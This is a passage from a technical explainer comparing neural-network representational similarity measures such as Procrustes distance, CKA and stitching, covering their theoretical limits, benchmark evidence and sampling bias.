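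Two layers can also agree on average but disagree on particular targets. For example, two layers with one neuron each and a correlation of 0.5 between the neurons have a CKA of 0.25. When both neurons are rescaled to size 1, the formula of Harvey and colleagues gives an agreement of 0.375 for the best target and −0.125 for the worst, so the two readouts point in opposing directions for some targets.

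### What the Procrustes distance guarantees

Harvey and colleagues proved that the Procrustes distance and the difference between readouts bound each other, even though the distance isn't an average of this kind. The result is simplest if a = 0 and b is the layer's total variance, because both kernel matrices then have trace 1 and the clouds being compared are pre-shapes. The gap, defined as the average squared difference between the readouts, summed over the inputs, then equals ‖K_X − K_Y‖².

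The limits depend on the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions a matrix effectively uses. For a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

(|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10. The earlier layer with one large component and a hundred small ones occupies 101 dimensions, but its participation ratio is only about 4. The limits use the participation ratio R of the difference K_X − K_Y. Because the traces are equal, the eigenvalues of this difference sum to zero, so R is at least 2.

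The square root of R × gap is the nuclear norm of K_X − K_Y. Known inequalities for the Bures distance, which equals the Procrustes distance, then give

2 − 2 cos θ ≤ √(R × gap) ≤ 2 sin θ

The left-hand side is the squared Procrustes distance between the pre-shapes. The table shows what a gap of 0.04 implies.

| Participation ratio R | Squared Procrustes distance | Angle θ | Largest possible gap |
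|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 8° to 31° | 2 |
| 50 | 0.59 to 1.41 | 45° to 73° | 0.08 |

A small angle forces the gap to be small. At 10 degrees, the gap can't exceed 0.06 for any R. A small gap forces the angle to be small only when R is small, since at an R of 50, a gap of 0.04 requires an angle of at least 45 degrees. Harvey and colleagues conclude that Procrustes is the stricter measure of difference.

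However, the gap can be small even when the readouts are unrelated, if both readouts are small. Suppose two layers have 25 equally strong components each and none in common. The layers are 90 degrees apart, but the average squared size of each readout is just 0.04, so the gap is only 0.08. CKA divides by the readouts' sizes and is zero here.

Deleting the hundred small components is a better example of a large distance with similar readouts, because it moved the layer 45 degrees but barely changed CKA. The guarantee for small distances has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 equal singular values, making one of them four times larger moves the layer only 16 degrees, but the gap is 0.017, which is larger than the original layer's average squared readout of 0.010.

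### Where the guarantee stops

Random, uncorrelated targets are unlike the targets in most real tasks. They give two nearly identical photographs of a cat unrelated values, whereas a real task usually gives them the same label. Harvey and colleagues show how to replace these targets with a distribution that favors similar values for similar inputs, but CKA and the limits above assume uncorrelated targets.

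The average may also be a poor guide to one specific task. With 1,000 inputs, a gap of 0.04 and R = 2, the squared difference averages 0.00004 over targets of length 1 but reaches 0.02 for the worst one, 500 times the average. Boix-Adserà and colleagues address this problem by showing that GULP limits the difference in prediction performance uniformly over all regularized linear tasks.

Even a uniform limit applies only to decoders with penalized weights. A task may depend on a direction with little variance, which a penalized decoder barely uses but a later layer with large weights can amplify. In the layer with a hundred small components, each of them holds 0.5% of the variance. Deleting one moves the layer by only 4 degrees, but if a task depends on that component alone, the layer can no longer support it. (Noise in the activations would make such a faint signal harder to use in practice.)

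Real networks also use nonlinear readouts. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) interprets Procrustes and similar measures as estimates of the information that a given class of decoders can extract. Two layers that differ under a rigid map may be equivalent under a more flexible one, so whether they carry the same usable information depends on the decoder.

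The distance also depends on which inputs are used. If all the photographs show daytime scenes, a small distance doesn't limit how differently the networks can respond to night scenes.

### The same task with a different geometry

Trained networks provide evidence that similar geometry and similar computation do not always occur together. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks: remembering three binary values, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals. The networks varied in architecture, activation function, size, regularization and random seed.

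They compared the networks' geometry using SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards directions with little variance. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. CKA gave similar groupings. They then looked for fixed points, states where a network stays, or nearly stays, if its input doesn't change. In the memory task, these included the eight stable states described earlier and unstable ones between them that directed activity toward the right memory. The pattern of transitions between these points was much the same in every architecture.

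The agreement wasn't complete, since the fixed points in the signal-adding task still clustered by activation function. But the geometric scores could be misleading. In one example from that task, a trained network scored as more similar to two untrained networks than to a trained network with a different activation function. None of these tests used Procrustes distance, although it also grouped networks by architecture in the later study of the memory task described above. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report a similar failure for RSA, which rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models.

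#### Easy features take up more room

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that a network can rely on a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its representations. They trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both features perfectly, and the last hidden layer supplied one output for each.

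*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. The network still used the hard feature. Shifting the activations along that feature's direction reversed the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy one.

Given these percentages, deleting the easy feature would move the layer by a shape distance of at least 45 degrees, while deleting the hard one would move it about 13 degrees. Either deletion would destroy one of the network's two abilities. If the features and the remaining activity occupy separate directions, CKA between the original and altered layers would stay above 0.99 after the hard feature is deleted.

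Learning order partly explains the imbalance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these produce different hidden activity. A feature's frequency in the training data also affected its share of the variance. The bias toward easy features was common, but with some optimizers, moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly reversed it by the end of training.

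As a result, comparisons can rank networks in the wrong order. Under RSA, two networks that both learned hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that learned only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this also affects comparisons with brains. Researchers often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the highest score a model could achieve. If two brains compute the same hard feature in different ways, that ceiling leaves out part of the computation.

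### How far can function and geometry separate?

In these experiments, training determined the geometry. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) later studied which geometries are possible for a given function, using linear networks with two layers of weights. With enough hidden neurons, the geometry can vary even more than the invertible linear maps discussed earlier allow. They arranged the hidden responses to a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the output.

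They did something similar with a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

Function can also change while the geometry stays the same. If two networks have identical hidden layers but output weights of opposite sign, the distance between the layers is zero and the outputs are opposite. This is compatible with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, which finds that similar representations are sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. That paper measures functional similarity by stitching, which means training a map that feeds one network's activity into the later layers of another. Stitching therefore tests what a newly trained map can extract from a network's activity,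 rather than what the network's own output weights do with it.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (September 2026). They showed that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function affects the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

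A shape distance can be misleading because it depends on neurons that the network doesn't use. Suppose we add a neuron whose output weights are all zero, so it can't affect the network's output. If its responses are uncorrelated with those of the other neurons and have as much variance as all of them combined, the layer's new shape is 45 degrees from its original one. If we instead add the same neuron to two unrelated networks and scale its responses until they account for 99% of the variance in each layer, the two layers are at most about 8 degrees apart.

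Theiss and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and similar activation functions, networks that compute the same function can have different similarity scores with a reference network. The range of possible scores grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit, which depends on the inputs and the reference network but not on the function. Their score is a correlation between kernel matrices, not a shape distance, and the proof doesn't show which scores training usually produces.

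*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) changes how a population of neurons is organized while keeping scores such as RSA, CKA and Procrustes matched. It stresses that these measures were never meant to show that two networks have the same mechanism. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines how language models represent numbers on either side of a change in digit count, such as 99 and 100. The two groups of numbers were most clearly separated in layers 16 to 27, but replacing activity there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. The computation seemed to happen in earlier layers, where the geometry was still forming.

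#### When function does fix the geometry

Distance and function are linked under some conditions. Braun and colleagues asked which of the many equivalent linear networks are most robust to small random errors in their weights. Strong hidden activity amplifies errors in the output weights, and large output weights amplify errors in the earlier weights. The most robust networks therefore minimize the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights. All such solutions to a given task have the same kernel matrix, so the shape distance between their hidden layers is zero. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or good performance on new data does not force the kernel matrices to match.

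Training that favors small weights may push real networks in this direction, which could explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency of some training methods, not a general rule.

Theiss and colleagues found a similar result for nonlinear networks. They studied a set of changes to a network that preserve its function. Under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight networks related by these changes have the same kernel matrix, however many neurons they have. But networks that solve the same task can still have different geometries if they compute different functions. The researchers trained networks with two hidden neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The solutions fell into two families that gave the same answers to the four possible inputs but computed different functions in between, and the kernel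 matrices of the two families were almost uncorrelated.

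## Which measure best tracks how networks behave?

Networks that perform the same task can have quite different geometries, but ordinary training may rarely produce the extreme cases. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which measure best tracks behavior in trained networks. Several groups have collected networks known to behave differently and tested whether the distances between them reflect those differences. Procrustes distance does fairly well in most of these tests, but no measure is best in all of them, and the ranking depends on the behavior being tested.

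### The 2021 test

Ding and colleagues judged measures by whether they are sensitive, meaning they respond to changes that alter what a network can do, and specific, meaning they are unaffected by changes that don't. They compared CKA, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) and the squared Procrustes distance between clouds of size 1. PWCCA averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of a layer's activity.

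A test of specificity used five pairs of BERT models, early language models with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed, so corresponding layers should be close. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did best, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layer 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

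To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the layer's activity, to tell positive from negative movie reviews. A measure counted as detecting the deletion once it put the altered layer farther from the original than a change of random seed would. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The probe's accuracy there was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

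| Measure | Share deleted before detection | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

CKA is the last measure to detect a change because it gives little weight to small components. By the time it does, the probe's advantage over guessing on that layer has fallen by more than half.

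### Distance against accuracy

These two tests rely on intuitions about which networks should be similar. Ding and colleagues used a score instead. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they recorded its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps. This correlation is 1 if both put the representations in the same order, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

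The most accurate representation serves as the reference because two poor networks with the same accuracy can make entirely different mistakes, and their representations would then be far apart.

The full benchmark has 30,480 examples from BERT models and ResNet-14, a small image classifier. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for each test. PWCCA has no values for the image tests because the ResNet-14 layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

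| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth and seed | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer depth and seed | Movie reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed | Movie reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
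| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Layer depth and seed | CIFAR-100 images (probe) | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Layer depth and seed | House numbers (probe) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

Procrustes distance is never last on the six language tests, but it is first on only one. Its average rank correlation on those tests is 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. On the three image tests, the averages are 0.303 for Procrustes and 0.307 for CKA, but Procrustes is ahead on all three by Kendall's τ, another rank correlation.

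The test with misleading sentence pairs used 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on familiar kinds of pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where the sentences share words but the first doesn't imply the second. All three measures partly predicted these differences, even though they were computed only from the models' responses to familiar pairs. Changing the seed can therefore change how a model behaves, and some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against PWCCA in the first test helped it here.

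All three measures largely failed on the antonym, number and corrupted-image tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little, or that the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds is harder to account for. They offer these cases as a challenge for future measures.

The corrupted-image test also accounts for 26,600 of the 30,480 examples. It has 1,400 representations (100 networks with 14 layers each), each counted once for each of 19 kinds of corruption. The evidence in favor of Procrustes comes from the other 3,880 examples.

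These 2021 results cover three main measures and two kinds of network. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists other studies in which different measures did best. In one, Procrustes and CKA both tracked behavior better than CCA-based measures. In another, GULP, a distance based on ridge regression, did better than CKA and CCA.

### Twenty-four measures on three kinds of data

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and much broader comparison, tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). The current version includes SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. All but one of the six tests compare the networks' last hidden layers.

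Two tests use the networks' predictions as the ground truth. They take ten networks that differ only in seed and ask whether more distant pairs differ more in accuracy, or in their answers to individual inputs. The other four rely on how the researchers built the networks:

- In the random-label test, some networks learned the correct labels and others memorized partly or wholly random ones.
- In the shortcut test, the training data contained an artificial clue to the answer, and the clue was more reliable for some networks than for others.
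- In the augmentation test, the networks trained on data altered to different degrees.
- In the layer test, layers that are close together in one network should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. ReSi scores this by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every within-group pair ranks above every other pair. Random ranking scores roughly the share of pairs that come from the same group. This share is about 0.44 with two groups of five networks but 0.17 with five such groups, so scores from tests with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable.

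The next table shows two examples, BERT on movie reviews and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's set of nearest neighbors overlaps between two networks. The first, second and last rows are rank correlations, and the second row compares distances with differences in the predicted probabilities.

| Test | Procrustes, BERT | CKA, BERT | Jaccard, BERT | Procrustes, ResNet | CKA, ResNet | Jaccard, ResNet |
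|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

CKA scores at least as high as Procrustes in ten of these twelve comparisons. Over all the tests, though, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity does best on images, and measures based on neighbors do well on graphs. Procrustes distance always ranks in the top half but never first overall. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit the task.

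Rescaling the clouds before comparing them also affects the results. The Riemannian shape distance and the squared Procrustes distance between rescaled clouds get identical scores in every example because they always rank pairs in the same order. Keeping size in the Procrustes distance raises its score on BERT's random-label test from 0.49 to 0.86, so the strength of the responses helps reveal which networks memorized their labels. On one graph network, however, keeping size lowers the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18.

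GULP limits how much the predictions of regularized linear readouts can differ, but this theoretical guarantee doesn't ensure a good ranking. On BERT, GULP's correlation was −0.36 with accuracy differences and −0.30 with output differences. The guarantee limits only the largest possible difference, which does little to determine the order of the actual differences below it.

### Stitching as an alternative

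Researchers can also test behavior directly by stitching two networks together with a trained map and measuring the accuracy of the result. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show that this accuracy depends heavily on how researchers train the map.

The usual method, task loss matching, adjusts the map so that the combined network gives as many correct answers as possible. Direct matching instead fits the map so that its output resembles the second network's normal activity at that point. Balogh and Jelasity compared both methods with CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10.

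They first checked whether each layer is most similar to itself, and then whether it is more similar to the corresponding layer of another network than to that network's other layers. The table gives the share of correct identifications. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNet's eight blocks and 8.3% for the transformer's twelve.

| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
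|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Stitching, task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize each layer's normal activity and found that the trained maps produced activity unlike anything the second network normally receives, yet the later layers still turned it into correct answers. High accuracy after stitching therefore shows that a map can extract the answer, but the two layers may have little else in common. A failure to stitch is still good evidence of a functional difference.

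Stitching scores can also depend on the direction of the map. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself maps one to the other. The reverse may fail if the layer discards information. The paper therefore tests both directions and keeps the lower score.

Procrustes distance does little better than guessing at finding a layer's counterpart, which fits its modest specificity in the BERT test. Size may be part of the reason. The formula in Balogh and Jelasity's main text keeps differences in size, and centering is the only preprocessing they state. Ding and colleagues, in contrast, rescaled every cloud. Without rescaling, two corresponding layers of size 10 with a shape cosine of 0.4 have a squared distance of 120, while the squared distance from the first layer to a layer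 of size 1 that has nothing in common with it is only 101.

Balogh and Jelasity also repeated the 2021 tests on image networks trained on three datasets. In the deletion test, by Spearman's correlation, Procrustes beat CKA on all three transformers and lost to it on all three ResNets. In the layer-depth test, Procrustes never beat CKA, and on one transformer it had no significant correlation with accuracy. They conclude that its results are too inconsistent for it to be the preferred baseline.

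Stitching by direct matching had correlations of at least 0.86 in all twelve settings. But it has an advantage in this comparison, because both its score and the ground truth are classification accuracies. It also needs a task and a working second network, while a distance between two tables of activations needs neither.

### When the score becomes the target

Another way to test a measure is to change a representation until its similarity score is high and check whether the behavior also becomes more similar. Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked how well a decoder could read task information from the noise, such as whether the monkey was attending to color or motion.

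No single score marked a good match. For one set of recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the noise held 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between recordings. On the study's Procrustes score, which falls linearly from 1 at an angle of 0 degrees to 0 at 90 degrees, a score above 0.5 (an angle below 45 degrees) was enough for the prefrontal recordings, while recordings from the frontal eye field needed a score above 0.8 (an angle below 18 degrees).

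For the frontal eye field, CKA between the adjusted noise and the real recordings could come close to 1 while the decoder did worse on the noise. In some other cases the decoder did better on the noise than on the recordings. Removing the recordings' small components did not explain this. These results show that decoding can differ even when the score is high, but adjusted noise is not a trained network, and trained networks may not show the same differences.

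#### Changing CKA without changing the answers

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) changed a network's CKA scores while keeping its behavior nearly fixed. They trained an image classifier further to reproduce its original outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA values between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike by CKA, and 85.4% after they made the layers look as different as possible. They also made the table of CKA values into pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.7%.

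In the network whose layers they made more alike, the last hidden layer had changed in a simple way: some images of a single class had moved far from the rest. Davari and colleagues had proved that such a move can greatly lower CKA between a layer and its altered copy. Suppose a share ρ of the points stays in place and the others all move by the same large distance in one direction. As that distance grows, CKA approaches

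(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / v) × √R

where m is the average of the points that stay, v is the average squared distance from the center in the original layer, and R is its participation ratio. If the next layer's weights ignore the direction of the move, the network's answers don't change at all.

Davari and colleagues suggest using Procrustes distance alongside CKA, but it has a milder form of the same weakness, since moving a single image can make two otherwise identical layers look quite different by either measure. The moved cloud ends up stretched along a single direction, so the earlier formula for clouds of rank 1 applies, and the squared shape cosine approaches the same expression without √R. The shape cosine therefore falls more slowly than CKA. With 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 25, moving one image in a new direction to 100 times the typical distance from the center lowers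 CKA between the two versions to about 0.20 and the shape cosine to about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

#### Procrustes distance as a training goal

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In 2025, *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* added the Procrustes distance between the student's and teacher's hidden layers to the training loss. If the distance captures something that matters for behavior, reducing it should produce a better student.

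The teacher was a 24-layer BERT model and the student had six layers. The study used the three language tasks on which the student lagged furthest behind the teacher: judging grammar, judging whether one sentence implies another, and recognizing paraphrases. The table shows the results of aligning only the middle layers. The grammar score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

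| Training signals | Grammar | Implication | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| Outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| Outputs and Procrustes | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| CKA alone | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes alone | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

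With all three signals, Procrustes gave the best student on every task. Without the labels, CKA did better on every task, so Procrustes' advantage depends on the rest of the training. Training on either measure alone gave poor results, because aligning a middle layer doesn't train the later layers to turn its activity into answers.

The gains were smaller for a larger pair of language models, in which a teacher with 13 billion parameters was used to train a student with 1.3 billion to follow instructions. Scores measured how much the student's answers overlapped with reference answers. Procrustes beat CKA by 0.11, 0.02 and 0.03 points on three test sets where scores were about 11, 18 and 8. Both beat distillation from outputs alone by larger margins, up to about 2 points on one set. Matching the geometry of hidden representations therefore seems to help, but the choice between Procrustes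 and CKA made little difference for these models.

### Is there one behavior to track?

These benchmarks give different results partly because they define behavior differently. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time have the same accuracy, but if they never err on the same input, they disagree on 20% of inputs. A measure that correctly rates them as different scores worse on a test based on accuracy and better on one based on individual answers. In the ReSi example with BERT, the Procrustes correlation is −0.14 on the accuracy test and 0.40 on the test of individual answers.

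Results also disagree because tests treat random seeds differently. A measure does better at matching corresponding layers if it is insensitive to differences between seeds, but a test on fine-tuned copies of one model requires it to detect those differences. No fixed measure can do both perfectly. The table compares the main choices of ground truth.

| Test | What counts as a real difference | Measures that did well |
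|---|---|---|
| Deleting small components | A loss of probe accuracy | PWCCA and Procrustes on BERT; mixed on images |
| Finding corresponding layers | A difference in depth, whatever the seed | CKA |
| Changing the fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | PWCCA, then Procrustes |
| Comparing individual outputs, in ReSi | Different predictions | Jaccard for images, distance correlation for language, RSA for graphs |

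The deletion test also favors measures that give weight to small components, because it removes those first. A test that weakened the largest component instead would favor CKA. The tests based on the networks' training have a different weakness, because networks trained differently may still learn similar solutions. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their networks behaved as intended, but note that networks with identical behavior can work differently inside.

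Tasks also differ in how much detail they require. If two layers contain the same information about dog breeds, they also contain the same information about whether an animal is a dog, but the reverse is not always true. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves this in general and treats reconstruction of the whole input as the most detailed task. A measure that registers every difference between breeds will therefore report many differences that do not matter for detecting dogs.

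In *Relating Representational Geometry to Cortical Geometry in the Visual Cortex*, Acosta, Conwell and colleagues use a ground truth that involves no task. They assume that nearby brain regions represent similar content. They used each measure to calculate distances between 11 visual regions from responses to 1,000 images, then compared these with distances along the surface of the brain. Across four people, the mismatch varied least for three shape metrics, including versions with whitening. This preliminary result shows consistency between people but doesn't establish a close match. The mismatch score also subtracts one kind of distance directly from the other, so it depends on their units.

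Work on larger language models shows that the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of task. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used a version of RSA that can give more weight to pairs of sentences close together. Agreement between models averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts, but fell to about 0.10 when they considered only the nearest 0.5% of neighbors.

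Wu and Khosla also compared the models on groups of sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. Agreement was 0.33 within these groups, compared with 0.48 across a mixed set, and Procrustes scores were also lowest within the groups. Among the changes of meaning they tried, agreement fell most when they altered logical scope, which determines what a word such as "not" or "every" applies to. They did not compare these scores with the models' answers. But if a behavior depends on such fine distinctions, a benchmark of varied sentences may mostly test how well a measure separates topics.

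## How far can a distance measured on limited, noisy data be trusted?

A shape distance calculated from a table of responses describes only the inputs in that table. Researchers usually want to know about a much larger population, such as all the photographs that two networks might ever process. Let x(z) and y(z) be the two networks' centered responses to an input z, written as rows. The squared Procrustes distance over the whole population is

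ρ² = min over Q of the average of ‖x(z) − y(z)Q‖² over all inputs z

where Q is an orthogonal transformation. From a sample of M inputs, the usual estimate of ρ² is P²/M, where P is the Procrustes distance between the two tables. This estimate tends to be too small, because the chosen Q is the one that fits the sampled inputs best, and part of that fit is luck. The angle θ tends to be too small for the same reason.

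### Unrelated networks that look identical

Suppose every activation in two networks is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The networks are unrelated, so the true angle between them is 90 degrees and the true CKA is 0. If each network has a million neurons and we compare them on three inputs, each response lies about 1,000 from the origin. Random directions in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two responses in the same network are about 1,414 apart. The three responses therefore form a nearly equilateral triangle in both networks, and a rotation can lay one triangle almost exactly on the other with the labels matching.

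The same happens with more inputs, as long as there are far more neurons than inputs. Gröger and colleagues use the fact that a random network's kernel matrix, divided by the number of neurons, approaches the identity matrix as the network gets wider. After centering, the two networks' kernel matrices are nearly proportional, so CKA is close to 1. Shape distances also depend only on the kernel matrices, so θ is close to 0.

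The table shows what random-matrix theory predicts for two unrelated layers of 512 such neurons.

| Inputs | Shape cosine | Angle θ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 13° | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 41° | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 55° | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 79° | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 87° | 0.01 |

Even with about 20 inputs per neuron, the angle is 11 degrees too small. Neurons in real layers are correlated, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but they show that a raw angle of 41 degrees may mean little.

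Full whitening makes the problem worse. If each layer has M − 1 neurons and its centered responses span all M − 1 available dimensions, whitening turns both clouds into the same regular figure, so the distance between them is zero whatever the networks compute.

### Adding more inputs

Williams and colleagues measured how quickly distances between convolutional networks stabilize as the number of inputs grows. Measures that allowed more flexible alignments needed more inputs. The distance between flattened layers was still rising with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while the distance whose alignment mixes only channels approached its final value sooner.

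The number of degrees of freedom helps explain the difference. In the earlier layer, which has 128 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, a rotation of the flattened activations has about 537 million degrees of freedom, and 10,000 images provide only 10,000 rows to fit it. A rotation of the channels has 8,128 degrees of freedom, and the same images provide 2.56 million rows, although rows from neighboring positions in an image are too similar to count as independent.

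Recalculating the distance on a quarter of the inputs helps estimate the error caused by having too few inputs. If the error halves whenever the number of inputs quadruples, as it does for unrelated networks with many inputs, then the error remaining with all the inputs is about as large as the change between the two results. For example, if the shape cosine falls from 0.50 on a quarter of the inputs to 0.40 on all of them, its true value would be near 0.30.

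### Bias in the standard estimate

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, traced the error to one term in the distance formula, the nuclear norm of the two clouds' overlap table, whose estimate tends to be too large. The formula also contains the sizes of the two clouds, but the estimates of the squared sizes are unbiased and converge quickly.

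Sampling noise tends to make the estimated Procrustes distance too small. The measured covariance between two unrelated neurons is positive in some samples and negative in others, and it averages zero. But the distance depends on the nuclear norm of the covariances, which for a single number is its absolute value, so the errors can't cancel. With N neurons in each network there are N² such covariances, and the best rotation fits their chance values as if they were real similarity. The bias is therefore largest for networks that are far apart, and it can make a collection of networks look more uniform than it is.

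Pospisil and colleagues derived limits on the error, assuming independent inputs and bounded responses. For N neurons and M inputs, their upper limit on the error in ρ²/N scales as N/√M, ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore takes four times as many inputs to halve this limit, or to keep it constant when the number of neurons doubles.

They also constructed a bad case from two unrelated networks whose neurons respond with B or −B at random. When N is large and M much larger, the error in ρ²/N is

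(16B² / 3π) √(N/M)

In this case, doubling the number of neurons requires only twice as many inputs. The true requirement in the worst case may lie anywhere between the two results, but in both, the error falls no faster than 1/√M.

The upper limit is useful for planning how to scale up an experiment, but not for putting error bars on a result. With B = 1, 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, it allows an error of about 27 in a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 2. Bringing the limit below 2 would take about 1.8 million inputs.

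#### An estimator based on moments

Pospisil and colleagues also designed an estimator with less bias. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the squared singular values of the true covariance table between the networks. The nuclear norm is √λ₁ + √λ₂ + …, which is hard to estimate without bias. But sums of whole powers, called moments, are easier:

W_p = λ₁ᵖ + λ₂ᵖ + …

The estimate of W₁ is an average over many pairs of different inputs. For each pair, the inner product of one network's responses to the two inputs is multiplied by the inner product of the other network's responses. Accidental agreement on one input is independent of accidental agreement on another, so it averages out. Estimating a higher moment, the pth, works the same way but needs chains of 2p different inputs.

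The next step replaces the square root with a polynomial, γ₀ + γ₁λ + γ₂λ² + …, up to some highest power. Adding this up over all the λ's gives

‖C‖∗ ≈ γ₀N + γ₁W₁ + γ₂W₂ + …

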